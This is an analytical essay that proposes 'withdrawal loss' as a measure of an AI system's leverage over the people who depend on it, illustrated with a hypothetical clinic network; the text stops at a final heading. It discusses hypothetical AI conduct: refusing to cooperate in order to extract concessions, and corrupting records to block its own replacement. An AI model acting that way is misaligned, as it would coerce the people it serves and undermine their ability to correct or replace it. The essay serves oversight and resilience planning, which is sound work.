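# Measuring an AI system's leverage by what people would lose if it stopped cooperating

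## Power as another party's dependence

An AI system has leverage over people when they would lose something if it refused to work. It can have this leverage without owning anything or having many options. For example, scheduling software has no money or property, but if a hospital has let go the staff who did the scheduling by hand, patients will suffer when the software stops. One way to measure this leverage is the withdrawal loss, which is the difference between what people can achieve while the system cooperates and what they can achieve with their best alternative once it refuses. That alternative might be another supplier, manual work, staff who relearn old skills, or a mix of these. No published measure appears to take exactly this form, but its parts come from sociology, game theory and recent papers on AI.

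Writers on AI safety have described this kind of dependence without measuring it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organizations that have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but find it hard to step in because they have no workable replacement. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists reasons why the people in charge may hesitate to take a system offline even when they see that they should: lost revenue, disrupted services, investors who resist limits, and reputations tied to the project. Only lost revenue and disrupted services count toward a withdrawal loss. A manager who keeps a system running to avoid admitting a mistake would still have that reason even if a perfect substitute were available.

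### A property of the relation

The oldest part of the measure is a theory of power from sociology. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power is "a property of the social relation", so "X has power" is meaningless until we specify over whom. He objected to earlier studies of towns and groups that ranked people by power and treated the ranking as the power structure. The same person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another, and often such relations cannot be reduced to a ranking. A person's wealth or skill has no fixed place in the theory because it may matter a great deal in one relation and not at all in another.

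One party's power over another comes from the other's dependence. A depends on B if B's actions help A get something A wants. Dependence rises with A's "motivational investment" in the goals that B mediates, meaning how much A wants them, and falls as those goals become more available to A outside the relation. The drawbacks of the alternatives also count. A second job offer makes an employee less dependent on the present employer, but the offer makes less difference if taking it would mean travelling two hours a day. Emerson noted the similarity to opportunity cost in economics, on which the economist John Harsanyi built a measure of power in the same year. Emerson's own example was a home builder who needs a loan. The builder's dependence on a loan agency grows with the desire for the house and shrinks with every other agency willing to lend.

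Power itself he defined as the amount of resistance in B that A could potentially overcome. The theory then rests on one equation:

Pab = Dba

The power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A (Pab = Dba). Dependence usually runs both ways, so B also has power over A, equal to A's dependence on B (Pba = Dab). A's power advantage is Pab minus Pba. Both powers can still be large when the difference is zero. For example, two accomplices who could each ruin the other have equal power, and each has far more control over the other than either would have over a casual friend.

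The word "potentially" matters for AI. Power in this sense is visible only when A makes a demand that B would rather not meet, so a system that has never made such a demand may still have a great deal of leverage. A withdrawal loss measures dependence, the right-hand side of the equation. The theory assumes that power, the left-hand side, equals dependence, so the loss alone doesn't establish how much a system could actually extract.

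Emerson defined dependence for persons and groups, but his definition also covers people's dependence on an AI system because it puts no condition on the motives of the party they depend on. A farmer can depend on a river, for example. Describing the AI's own dependence is harder because it credits the system with goals. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) infers a population's preferences from what its members reliably do, without making claims about inner states. The paper takes from biology the idea of leverage as the ability to withhold something a partner needs. It measures the AI's dependence on people by the fraction of its productivity that it would keep if people no longer had the resources to supply labor, institutions and infrastructure, where 0 means full dependence and 1 means none.

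Both variables, the user's investment and the available alternatives, appear in records of people using AI systems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a cluster of users with severe reliance on an assistant, who consulted it over 40 to more than 300 exchanges on medicine, law, parenting, work and whether to shower before eating. They had a great deal invested. Many also dismissed the alternatives, saying that therapy had never worked or that family would not help, and they showed acute distress about message limits. These are extreme cases, and a person who dismisses their family's help may still have it. A measure based on the best alternative would count the help that exists, so it could come out lower than the dependence such a user feels. Sometimes, though, the alternative really is worse because of the user's history with the assistant. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry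 in Human–AI Relationships*, apply power-dependence theory to assistants that store years of conversation which the user cannot reconstruct without them. As those records accumulate, a rival assistant without them becomes a poorer substitute.

An unbalanced relation tends to change, and according to the theory it can move toward balance in only four ways. The weaker party can come to want the goods less or find other sources of them. The stronger party can come to want more from the weaker one, typically because the weaker one grants it status, or it can lose its own alternatives, as an employer does when workers who once bargained individually form a union.

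### What the theory leaves open

Emerson committed himself only to the direction of each variable's effect and called the way the two combine "an empirical question," although the definition's wording, direct and inverse proportion, suggests dividing investment by availability. The choice of formula matters if, for example, a group of clinics could replace its AI system overnight, at no cost, with another just as good. Subtracting what the clinics can do without the first system from what they can do with it gives zero. Dividing how much they care about their patients by how available the substitute is gives a result above zero however good the substitute is, and the result rises if they come to care more. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the system has a hold over the clinics, since they would lose nothing by switching.

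He also declined to offer an operational definition, meaning a procedure for measuring the concept in a particular study. The concept was meant to cover playmates, lovers and nations, and he saw no reason to expect one procedure to suit them all, or even to expect two good procedures to give matching results in the same study. The withdrawal loss is only one possible measure.

The evidence in the 1962 paper bears only on the direction of the relationship between dependence and power. In two experiments, members conformed to a group more when they had more invested in it, and less when other groups accepted them. Later sociologists supplied a formula based on subtraction for one setting, networks of people who trade with one another. Chakraborty, Judd and colleagues (2010) explain in *A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks* that, in Karen Cook and Toshio Yamagishi's theory, a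 trader's benefit from a deal is what the trader earns minus the outside option, the best offer that trader could rationally get from someone else. The theory predicts that two partners will agree to a deal in which their benefits are equal. Bonacich (2011), in *The Power-Dependence Solution to Five Exchange Networks*, describes the same solution as the one in which both partners have equally good alternatives outside the exchange.

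The theory predicted bargaining outcomes only moderately well. Chakraborty and colleagues put 36 people at a time into networks where each pair of neighbors could split $2 if they agreed on the shares. Position in the network affected earnings, and people with more potential partners tended to bargain better. But more than a third of the deals were equal splits, and players rarely agreed to give one side nearly everything, as the theory predicts they will for some positions. Subtracting the outside option can therefore be a sound way to measure dependence but still overstate how much the stronger party gets.

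### The vocabulary of decisions

Expressing "what people can achieve" as a number requires a few terms from the mathematics of decision-making, which an invented example will illustrate. A network of clinics uses an AI system to read scans and book appointments. The system owns nothing and can access nothing outside the clinics' records. The managers want to treat as many patients as they can over the next two months.

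At the start of each month the network is in one of two states. It is clear, or it is backlogged. A state is a description of the situation that contains everything relevant to what may happen next. The managers then choose an action, which here means full intake of new patients or reduced intake. While the AI system does its work, the results are these:

| State | Action | Patients treated this month | State next month |
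|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Full intake | 1,000 | Clear (80%) or backlogged (20%) |
| Clear | Reduced intake | 900 | Clear |
| Backlogged | Full intake | 600 | Backlogged |
| Backlogged | Reduced intake | 500 | Clear |

The last column is a small world model that gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. The reward is the number of patients treated. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state the managers may be in, and its value is the total reward they can expect if they follow it from a given starting point.

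If the managers start from a clear state and choose full intake in both months, they treat 1,000 patients in the first month and an average of 920 in the second (1,000 with probability 0.8 and 600 with probability 0.2), for an expected total of 1,920. Reduced intake in the first month treats 900 patients and guarantees 1,000 in the second, for a total of 1,900, so full intake is slightly better. From a backlogged state, reduced intake in the first month is better. It treats 500 patients and clears the backlog, which allows 1,000 in the second month, for a total of 1,500, while full intake in both months treats only 1,200. In the second month, full intake is best in either state because there is no later month to protect.

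The highest value that any policy can reach from a given state, for a given goal, is the attainable utility of that state. For the clinics it is 1,920 from clear and 1,500 from backlogged. (Many models multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, so that distant ones count for less. The clinics count both months alike.)

Every row of the table assumes that the AI system works, but a month's outcome depends on what the managers and the system do together. A Markov game is a decision problem in which several parties act and their joint actions determine the next state. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) uses this setting and defines a player's best response as the policy that serves that player best when everyone else's policy stays fixed. So 1,920 is what the managers get from a best response to an AI system that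 always works. For months in which the system refuses, they would need a second table and probably a different best response.

### Measures that count the AI's own options

Most formal work on the power of AI systems measures what the system itself can reach, not what others would lose without it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines an agent's power in a state as its attainable utility averaged over many possible goals, excluding the reward for its current state and rescaling the result. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent trapped in a final state scores 1/2, and one that can settle in either of two states scores up to 2/3. This definition suits the paper's question of whether agents with very different goals would tend to keep their options open. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner,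 2025) likewise estimates an agent's influence on its own future states. The clinics' system would score low on such measures because it can only work or refuse. If every radiologist in the region retired, the system would have the same two actions, but its refusal would harm the clinics far more. If the model's states record the backlog, the system gets some credit for being able to cause one, but no more than it would for being able to change the color of the appointment cards, because the average runs over goals the AI might have and gives no special weight to what patients need. Such measures can also overstate leverage, since an agent that roams freely through a vast simulated world scores high even though nobody would lose anything if it stopped.

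The same viewpoint appears in work on limiting side effects. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a method that penalizes an agent whenever it changes its own ability to complete a set of extra tasks. Heitzig and Potham point out in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) that such penalties are defined from the agent's perspective and do not measure what humans can do.

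Some exceptions come closer to dependence. Li and Dennis measure one player's power over another as the reward the other would lose if the first acted as harmfully as possible for a single step. In one of their games, a player can choose a move worth 3 points that lets the partner take away all 3, or a safer move worth 2 whatever the partner does. A player who puts a weight of more than one third on avoiding the partner's power should choose the safer move. This measures a relation between players, as the 1962 theory requires. But it considers the worst available action, which may be far worse than a refusal. It also assumes that all players return to their existing policies after that step, so the injured player's alternatives count only as far as the existing policy provides for them. De Luca (2025), in *Mapping Power Relations*, measures a wider range, from how well off one player is when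 another acts wholly to harm that player to how well off the player is when the other acts wholly in their favor, averaged over the attitudes the remaining players might take. The effect of a system merely ceasing to work lies somewhere within that range, but the measure does not show where.

Heitzig and Potham score a person's power by the chance that the person would attain each of many possible goals, given a model of how people behave and a policy for the AI. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) adopt that score in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* and hold the AI's policy fixed while they compute it. This gives one figure for what people can attain. Measuring their dependence on the AI takes two figures, one for a policy of cooperating and one for a policy of refusing.

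## The formula and a worked example

For people who start from a state s, the withdrawal loss is

L(s) = maxₕ V(s, h, C) − maxₕ V(s, h, R)

Here h is a policy for the people, C is a policy under which the AI cooperates, and R is a refusal policy, the exact behavior the analyst assumes for the AI when it does not cooperate. V(s, h, C) is the total value the people can expect, judged by what they themselves want, if they start from s and follow h while the AI follows C. The expression maxₕ is the highest value that any h can give, and the best h can differ between terms.

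The subtraction is the oldest published part of this formula. In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a country's total gain from trade equals how much poorer it would be if the trade stopped. Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, quotes this argument and finds the same idea, that to depend on someone is to be in a relationship you would lose something by breaking, in writers on world affairs as far back as Machiavelli. He distinguishes this from a looser sense of the word, in which one thing depends on another if it is merely affected by it. A clinic whose whole working day changes with its AI system's output depends on it in the looser sense, but might lose nothing by dropping the system.

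Cook and Yamagishi's theory, in which traders subtract their outside options, also has older roots. *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks* (2026) traces an equivalent concept to work by Rochford in 1984, and *A Natural Dynamics for Bargaining on Exchange Networks* (2009) traces it further back, to the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. In these theories a trader's gain depends on how the partners agreed to split the proceeds. The withdrawal loss is calculated under the current agreement, so if the clinics pay a fee for their system, the fee is already deducted from the formula's first term.

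The closest published measure comes from international trade. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) models 80 economies with 50 industries each. For each of the 3,160 pairs of countries, it cuts the trade between the two, lets buyers and sellers look for other partners, and computes how much economic activity each country loses. This is a withdrawal loss with one important difference. The formula above assumes that people respond as well as they can, but in this model a buyer who loses a supplier turns to its remaining suppliers in proportion to what it already bought from each, and 30% of the displaced trade never finds a new partner.

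### Twelve months at the clinics

In a month without a backlog, the clinic network's AI system lets it treat 1,000 patients. To simplify the arithmetic, we ignore the backlog and count ten patients as one point, so each month with the system is worth 100 points. The managers look 12 months ahead and weight each month equally. While the system cooperates, the most they can get is 1,200 points, by using it every month.

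Now suppose that the system stops on the first day and never resumes. Staff can read scans and take bookings by hand, which gives 40 points a month. The managers can also order a rival system. It takes three months to install, during which the staff work by hand, and it costs 30 points, the amount of care that the same money would have bought. After that it gives 90 points a month. Here are three of the plans open to them:

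| Plan after the refusal | Calculation | Points over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Manual work throughout | 12 × 40 | 480 |
| Order the rival at once | 3 × 40 + 9 × 90 − 30 | 900 |
| Wait three months, then order the rival | 6 × 40 + 6 × 90 − 30 | 750 |

The best plan is to order the rival at once, so the withdrawal loss is 1,200 − 900 = 300 points.

Comparing the AI system with manual work alone would give 720 instead. This figure exaggerates the system's leverage, because the managers would lose that much only if they did nothing about the refusal for a year. If keeping the system running meant giving up something worth 400 points, they would do better to let it stop and order the rival, but a manager who believed the figure of 720 would give in.

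The 300 points have three sources. The rival provides 10 points a month less than the original system, which comes to 120 over the year. For three months, the clinics get 40 points a month instead of the rival's 90, which adds 150. Installing the rival accounts for the remaining 30. So half the system's leverage comes from the delay in replacing it, and only two fifths from its advantage over the rival.

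The loss also depends on the state when the AI system refuses. If the managers had already installed the rival and kept it idle, they could switch on the first day and get 12 × 90 = 1,080 points. The loss would then fall to 120 points, even though the AI system would be just as capable.

### Where the best alternative enters

The formula has no separate term for the best alternative because the second maximum already includes it. Working by hand, ordering the rival, and any mixture of the two are all possible policies h, and the maximum is the value of the best one. An analyst who found a loss of 300 and then subtracted more because a rival exists would be counting the rival twice.

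This works only if the model includes ordering the rival among the managers' actions and its state records how far the installation has got. A model that leaves the rival out will return 720, and nothing in the result will show that an option is missing. Any workable plan for coping with the refusal sets an upper limit on the loss. If the first term is right at 1,200, a plan worth 750 after the refusal means that the loss is at most 450, even if nobody knows whether a better plan exists. Finding more plans can lower this limit but cannot raise it.

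The maximum also assumes that the managers know the system has stopped for good and respond perfectly from the first day. Real managers might spend three months hoping that it will start again, which would leave them with the 750 points in the last row of the table, a loss of 450. Heitzig and Potham avoid this assumption by modeling how people behave. They reject the idea that people play a best response to an AI's policy, because people cannot observe the policy. A prediction of the harm from a particular stoppage should also use such a model. The maximum instead measures how much people would lose even if they responded perfectly.

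### Difference or ratio

Emerson based dependence on two variables, and both appear in the formula. The first, A's investment in the goals that B mediates, corresponds to the weight that V gives to those goals, which affects both terms. If the managers came to care twice as much about every patient, the values would become 2,400 and 1,800, and the loss would double to 600. The other variable, the availability of those goals elsewhere, corresponds to the second term. That term also includes the drawbacks of the alternatives, which here are the 30 points for installation and the three slow months.

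The loss therefore rises in direct proportion to investment, as in Emerson's definition. But it falls by one point for each point added to the best alternative, not in inverse proportion to availability. Emerson left open how the two variables combine, so subtraction is compatible with his theory but not required by it.

Leverage can also be expressed as a ratio, the value with cooperation divided by the value after refusal. For the clinics this is 1,200 / 900, or about 1.33. The ratio has no units, so nobody has to decide what a point is worth. It also gives a sensible result of 1 when the substitute is perfect, unlike dividing investment by availability.

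The ratio's weakness is that it changes with things that have nothing to do with the AI. Suppose the network also gives vaccinations worth 1,000 points a year, without any help from the AI system. If the managers include the vaccinations in their accounts, the two values become 2,200 and 1,900. The ratio drops to about 1.16, but the difference is still 300, because the system's refusal would do the same harm as before. The zero point of a utility scale is a convention, like the zero of the Celsius scale, and moving it changes the ratio of two utilities but not their difference.

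Li and Dennis accept the same consequence for their own measure, which is also a difference. They say that if every action open to one player makes another player lose 10 points, the first has no power over the second on that account, because the loss is unavoidable. The first player is doing harm, but the harm gives that player nothing to offer or withhold.

### Absolute and relative loss

The network's loss of 300 points is hard to compare with another organization's loss. A village practice that treats far fewer patients and uses the same AI system might get 60 points a year with the system and at most 30 without it. Its absolute loss is 30 points, a tenth of the network's. Its relative loss, the absolute loss divided by what it achieves with the system, is 30 / 60 = 50%, while the network's is 300 / 1,200 = 25%. The system therefore has ten times as much leverage over the network when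 measured by absolute loss, but twice as much over the village practice when measured by relative loss.

Bhattathiripad and Veetil measure losses as a share of each economy, and this choice has a large effect on their results. In a break between Canada and the United States, Canada would lose 9.3% of its economic activity and the United States 1.0%. In a break between the United States and China, China would lose 1.4% and the United States 0.6%. They find that larger economies are more powerful on this measure, almost entirely because the same dollar loss is a smaller share of a larger economy, so much of the advantage of size would disappear if losses were counted in dollars. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) also uses percentage losses to define one country's power over another, on the grounds that they reflect losses per head, but it allows that a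 ratio of absolute losses is sometimes appropriate.

The relative loss is the better guide to how hard an AI system's refusal would hit a given organization, and so to how much pressure its managers would feel. A health ministry that wants to know how much care a refusal would put at risk needs the absolute loss, because percentages from organizations of different sizes can't be added to get a total.

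Dividing by size also brings back the zero-point problem. With the vaccinations included, the network's relative loss is 300 / 2,200, or about 14%, instead of 25%. Bhattathiripad and Veetil divide by a country's whole economic activity, not just its trade with the partner in question. For the clinics, that would mean including the vaccinations and everything else the network does. Either denominator can be defended, but readers need to know which one was used to make sense of the percentage. The absolute loss is the safer starting point, since anyone can divide it later.

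### Refusal and damage

An AI system might also cause damage when it stops working. Suppose the clinics' system corrupts the patient records when it stops, and restoring them uses up the equivalent of 50 points. The managers' best plan is still to order the rival at once, but they now end the year with 850 points instead of 900.

Let D be the policy under which the AI refuses and does this damage as well. People's total exposure is the difference between what they can achieve if it cooperates and what they can achieve if it follows D:

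E(s) = maxₕ V(s, h, C) − maxₕ V(s, h, D)

Subtracting the value after a plain refusal and adding it back changes nothing, but it splits the exposure into two parts:

E(s) = [maxₕ V(s, h, C) − maxₕ V(s, h, R)] + [maxₕ V(s, h, R) − maxₕ V(s, h, D)]

For the clinics, 1,200 − 850 = (1,200 − 900) + (900 − 850), or 350 = 300 + 50. The first bracket is the withdrawal loss, and the second is the further loss from active damage.

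The split depends on where the analyst draws the line between refusing and damaging. If the system stops halfway through updating the appointment book and leaves it disordered, one analyst might count the disorder as part of the refusal and another might count it as damage. This choice changes how many points go in each bracket but not the total.

Damage does most harm when it removes the alternative. Suppose the system could corrupt the records so badly that no rival could ever use them, but staff with paper charts could carry on as before. The managers would be left with manual work, which is worth 480 points. Their exposure would be 720, the same 300 from refusal plus 420 from damage. The figure of 720 is therefore right for a system that can stop and also block its own replacement, although it was wrong for a system that can only stop.

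The two parts of the loss need different precautions. A good backup of the records would save the clinics up to 50 points in the milder case and 420 in the worse one, but it would not reduce the withdrawal loss of 300. If the clinics arranged in advance for the rival to be installed in one month instead of three, they would get 40 + 11 × 90 − 30 = 1,000 points after a plain refusal, and the withdrawal loss would fall to 200. Restricting the system's access so that it can't alter records limits the damage but doesn't reduce its leverage from refusing.

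Existing measures tend to combine losses from refusal with losses from attack. For example, the worst action in Li and Dennis's measure may be a refusal, an attack or both. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) measures a person's power by the value they can guarantee, whatever an AI adviser says, by choosing the policy with the best worst case. This guaranteed value could replace the last term of E when nobody knows what damage to expect. The resulting exposure would be at least as large as for any particular kind of damage within the system's reach, but it would not show how much of the total came from refusal.

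Mohseni distinguishes two levels in a model of bargaining between humanity and AI. The no-interaction baseline is what people had before AI. The disagreement point is what they get if bargaining fails, and it can be lower than the baseline by a fraction that the model treats as the cost of conflict. An AI can cause this loss without violence, for example by outbidding people for land, energy and materials. The split between refusal and damage is similar, but it starts from what the clinics could achieve with their current staff after the AI system stopped, which is 900 points. That may be more or less than they achieved before they installed the system.

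### Extreme cases

If a perfect substitute is available immediately and at no cost, the withdrawal loss is zero and the system has no leverage from refusing, but it can still be dangerous. If the system could corrupt the records, the clinics' exposure would be 0 + 50, and more competitors would not reduce it.

At the other extreme, if there is no rival and nobody left who can do the work by hand, the second term is zero and the clinics lose all 1,200 points. Baldwin retells a story by the writer Norman Angell about two men in a leaky boat, far from shore, one rowing and the other bailing. If either stops, both drown, so neither can safely throw the other overboard. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) calls it strong dependence when one agent needs another, and weak dependence when it is merely better off relying on the other. The clinics are weakly dependent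 if they have a rival to turn to and strongly dependent if they have no alternative. The withdrawal loss puts a number on their dependence in each case. It can exceed the whole value of cooperation. If untreated patients grew sicker and the managers counted that as a negative value, the second term would fall below zero and the loss would be more than 1,200.

If an AI system's help is worthless, people lose nothing when it stops cooperating. The first term of the formula is a maximum over every policy the managers could follow, including policies that ignore the system. They would order the rival and get 900 points whether or not the useless system cooperated, so the loss is 900 − 900 = 0. Counting only the AI's contribution in the first term would wrongly give 0 − 900 = −900, as if the clinics would gain 900 points by getting rid of a useless program. The loss is also zero for a valuable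 system with a perfect substitute, because the substitute replaces everything the system provided. The measure does not distinguish between these two cases, but the distinction is unnecessary here because neither system gains any hold over people by refusing.

The loss can be negative only if people cannot ignore the AI. Suppose the staff habitually follow the system's suggestions, the suggestions are bad, and the managers cannot break the habit while the system is running. The clinics would then do better if the system stopped. Oberman models such a habit as the fraction of a person's behavior that follows an AI's advice, which the advice itself can increase. His index of disempowerment subtracts what the person actually attains with the adviser from what the person could have attained with no adviser at all. It therefore measures the loss from having the AI, whereas the withdrawal loss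 measures the loss from no longer having it.

Both losses can be large at once. Oberman gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later cannot reconstruct the route alone. His index compares this driver with the same driver a year ago, who still knew the way. One limitation he lists is that this baseline stays fixed while unassisted skill fades. The withdrawal loss is measured from the driver's present skill, so it grows as that skill fades, even if the directions never improve.

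## Choosing what counts as a loss

The clinics' loss of 300 points counts only patients treated. If the managers also cared about short waiting times, the same refusal would give a different figure. V in the formula stands for whatever the analyst decides to count, and there are four main candidates in the literature: the value people can get for one known goal, the average of that value over many possible goals, an information measure called empowerment, and a score for how many goals people can attain and how reliably.

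One patient's bookings show how the four differ. While the network's AI system takes bookings, the patient can pick any of four appointment times and is certain to get it. When the system refuses, staff take bookings by telephone and often make mistakes. She then has a one-in-two chance of getting the time she asked for and a one-in-six chance of getting each of the other three.

### Value for one known goal

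Suppose the patient can only come at nine o'clock. If that appointment is worth 1 to her and the others are worth 0, she can expect 1 with the system and 0.5 without it, so her loss is 0.5. To calculate this, the analyst needs her utility function, which assigns a number to how much she wants each outcome. The analyst can also use it to give partial credit for near misses. A patient who rated the four times 10, 9, 9 and 0 could expect 10 with the system and 8 without it (half of 10, plus a sixth of 18), a loss of only a fifth.

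This measure fits Emerson's theory best because it includes how much people want what they might lose. It leaves out things they might want later but don't want now, and it fails if the analyst has the goal wrong. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) lists several ways that can happen: people may pursue their stated goals badly, not know what their goals are, or change their minds. The goal is easier to identify for a clinic network with a published target than for a patient, but even the target may leave out things the managers would miss.

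### The average over many goals

An analyst who doesn't know the goal can average over several candidates. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) provides some evidence that this can work. It tests a penalty for side effects that discourages an agent from changing its own ability to complete extra tasks. In small grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals, used as the extra tasks, were enough to prevent side effects that nobody had specified. A factory robot that breaks expensive machinery, for example, makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one its designers meant to give it. If the abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, the average ability to achieve arbitrary goals may be a rough guide to the ability to achieve an unknown one.

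The same calculation works for a person, except that a withdrawal loss should count a gain in ability as negative. The penalty counts gains as well as losses so that the agent has no incentive to avoid being shut down.

The result depends heavily on which goals are averaged. If the patient might want any one of the four times and have no use for the others, her average falls from 1 to 0.5 without the system. If each time instead has a random worth to her between 0 and 1, she can expect 0.8 with the system, the average of the best of four random numbers, and 0.6 without it. The loss is then 0.2 instead of 0.5, although nothing about the bookings has changed.

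Most of that 0.6 is luck, because a patient given one of the four times at random would still average 0.5. Oberman objects to the average partly because people who are well rewarded whatever they do would score high even though they control nothing.

Measuring the clinics' loss raises a similar problem. If an analyst gives equal weight to treating patients and to another goal that the refusal wouldn't affect, the average loss is 150 points instead of 300.

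### Empowerment

Empowerment leaves goals out altogether. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005 as a measure of how much control an agent has over what happens next. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) gives a one-step version, which in the notation used here is

Emp(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

A is the action, S′ is the result, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each action. I is the mutual information between A and S′, which is the average number of bits that someone who saw only the result would learn about the action. The maximum of I over all ways of choosing actions is the channel capacity, the engineering term for the most information a noisy line can carry. *Empowerment* (2013) defines S′ as what the agent's own sensors register, so influence that the agent cannot perceive doesn't count.

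With the booking system, the patient's appointment identifies which of the four requests she made, so the channel capacity is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. When staff take the bookings, she gets the time she asked for with probability ½ and each of the other three with probability ⅙. If she asks for each time equally often, the four outcomes are equally likely, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty about which one she will get. Knowing her request still leaves ½ × log₂ 2 + 3 × ⅙ × log₂ 6, or about 1.79 bits. The channel capacity is the difference, about 0.21 bits. Empowerment therefore falls by about 90%, although her chance of getting the time she asked for falls by only half.

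An analyst can compute empowerment by knowing which actions people can take and what each one leads to, without knowing what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which this makes the measure seriously misleading. A person has three steps to reach one of four goals, and there are also seven switches that don't affect the goals. An assistant can either lock the switches and let the person reach every goal, or free the switches and block every goal. Empowerment is 3.7 bits in the first situation and 9 bits in the second. If an AI's refusal moved someone from the first situation to the second, they would lose everything they wanted, but their measured empowerment would rise by 5.3 bits.

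Empowerment also doesn't measure whether people get what they ask for. Suppose the staff consistently mixed up the four times, so that a request for nine o'clock always produced an appointment at ten, and so on. The patient's request would still determine the outcome, and her empowerment would stay at 2 bits.

Instead of the maximum mutual information, some papers use the mutual information that people's actual behavior produces, and call it effective empowerment. It is easier to estimate but less suited to measuring a withdrawal loss. A patient who always asks for nine o'clock has an effective empowerment of zero, because her request never varies and the outcome therefore gives no information about it. Her effective empowerment is zero both before and after the refusal, so she appears to lose nothing.

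*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that high effective empowerment guarantees a certain average reward if people's goals are spread evenly over all the possibilities and the time horizon is long enough. But people with low empowerment may still get high rewards, so a fall in empowerment does not establish that they are worse off.

### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham keep the bits but bring goals back in. For each goal g that a person might have, let q(g) be the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, reduced a little for each step of delay. Their measure of individual power is

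Pow(s) = log₂ Σ q(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all the person's possible goals, and the exponent ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1; the preferred value is 2. Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits. The patient therefore has log₂(4 × 1²) = 2 bits with the booking system and log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits without it.

They derive the formula from seven conditions. The first four are modest:

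- Only the attainment probabilities matter, and not which goal has which.
- Power rises whenever any goal becomes more attainable.
- A goal that is equally attainable in two situations has no effect on which of them gives more power.
- Adding an unattainable goal changes nothing.

The first four conditions together require power to be an increasing function of a sum with one term for each goal. The fifth, a preference for reliability, requires power to increase when probability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so each term must grow more than proportionally with the goal's probability. The sixth requires that delaying every goal equally not change which of two situations gives more power, which leaves only terms of the form q^ζ, where q is the probability and ζ is above 1. Finally, a person's power in two unrelated situations taken together must be the sum of their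 power in each, which requires the increasing function to be a logarithm.

Heitzig and Potham's earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), gives a simple reason for wanting reliability. It compares someone who can choose between two certain outcomes with someone who can choose between two coin tosses. An exponent of 1 would give both people 1 bit, and any higher exponent would give the person with certain outcomes more than the other.

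The argument for an exponent of 2 in particular is based on symmetry. A person who can bring about any of four outcomes has 2 bits of power. If the four outcomes occur at random whatever the person does, an exponent of 2 gives −2 bits, which Heitzig and Potham interpret as the opposite case, in which nature has all the power. If the same outcome occurs whatever the person does, neither the person nor nature has any power, and the score is 0.

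This choice has a large effect on the size of a loss. In the booking example, the refusal halves every probability, so the patient loses exactly ζ bits, and raising the exponent ζ from 1 to 3 triples the loss. Oddly, an exponent of 2 leaves the patient with 0 bits after the refusal, the same as a patient to whom the clinic assigns a fixed time without asking. Most people would probably prefer an even chance of the time they want, since a fixed time would suit them only a quarter of the time if they were equally likely to want any of the four.

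The analyst needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue each one. The model lets the measure account for human limits. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who usually picks the right option but makes more mistakes as the number of options grows. By their formula, with an exponent of 2, someone who chooses correctly between two options 95% of the time has the most power with about 18 options, and further options reduce it. If the AI system had been narrowing hundreds of available appointments to a short list, its refusal could reduce patients' power even if they could still book any of them. Empowerment would not include this loss because it does not account for mistakes.

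### Losing half of the options

Now suppose the system can reliably offer sixteen times and the staff can reliably offer only eight of them. Goal-attainment power falls from 4 bits to 3, and so does empowerment. If the patient can come at only one of the sixteen times, she loses either everything or nothing when the system refuses, depending on which eight remain. Both measures fall by 1 bit in either case.

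| Quantity | Four times, each half as reliable | Eight of sixteen times gone |
|---|---|---|
| Value for one known goal | 1 → 0.5 | 1 → 0 or 1 → 1 |
| Average over goals, only one time of any use | 1 → 0.5 | 1 → 0.5 |
| Average over goals, random worth for each time | 0.8 → 0.6 | 0.94 → 0.89 |
| Empowerment, in bits | 2 → 0.21 | 4 → 3 |
| Goal-attainment power with exponent 2, in bits | 2 → 0 | 4 → 3 |

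For a patient who might want any one of the times, the average chance of getting it halves in both columns. But goal-attainment power falls twice as far when every booking becomes unreliable as when half the times disappear, because the measure gives extra weight to reliability.

The loss of 1 bit also depends on how finely the analyst divides up the goals. If the analyst records each of the eight lost times as six ten-minute slots and leaves the other eight as whole hours, the patient loses 48 of 56 goals, and her power falls by 2.8 bits instead of 1. Heitzig and Potham warn about this kind of distortion and suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. The analyst then no longer chooses the list of goals, but somebody still has to decide how much detail the states contain.

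The measures also disagree in less contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and there was nothing like the useless switches. They ranked the states once by empowerment and once by a figure that rises with goal-attainment power. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean an identical order.

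### Adding up many people

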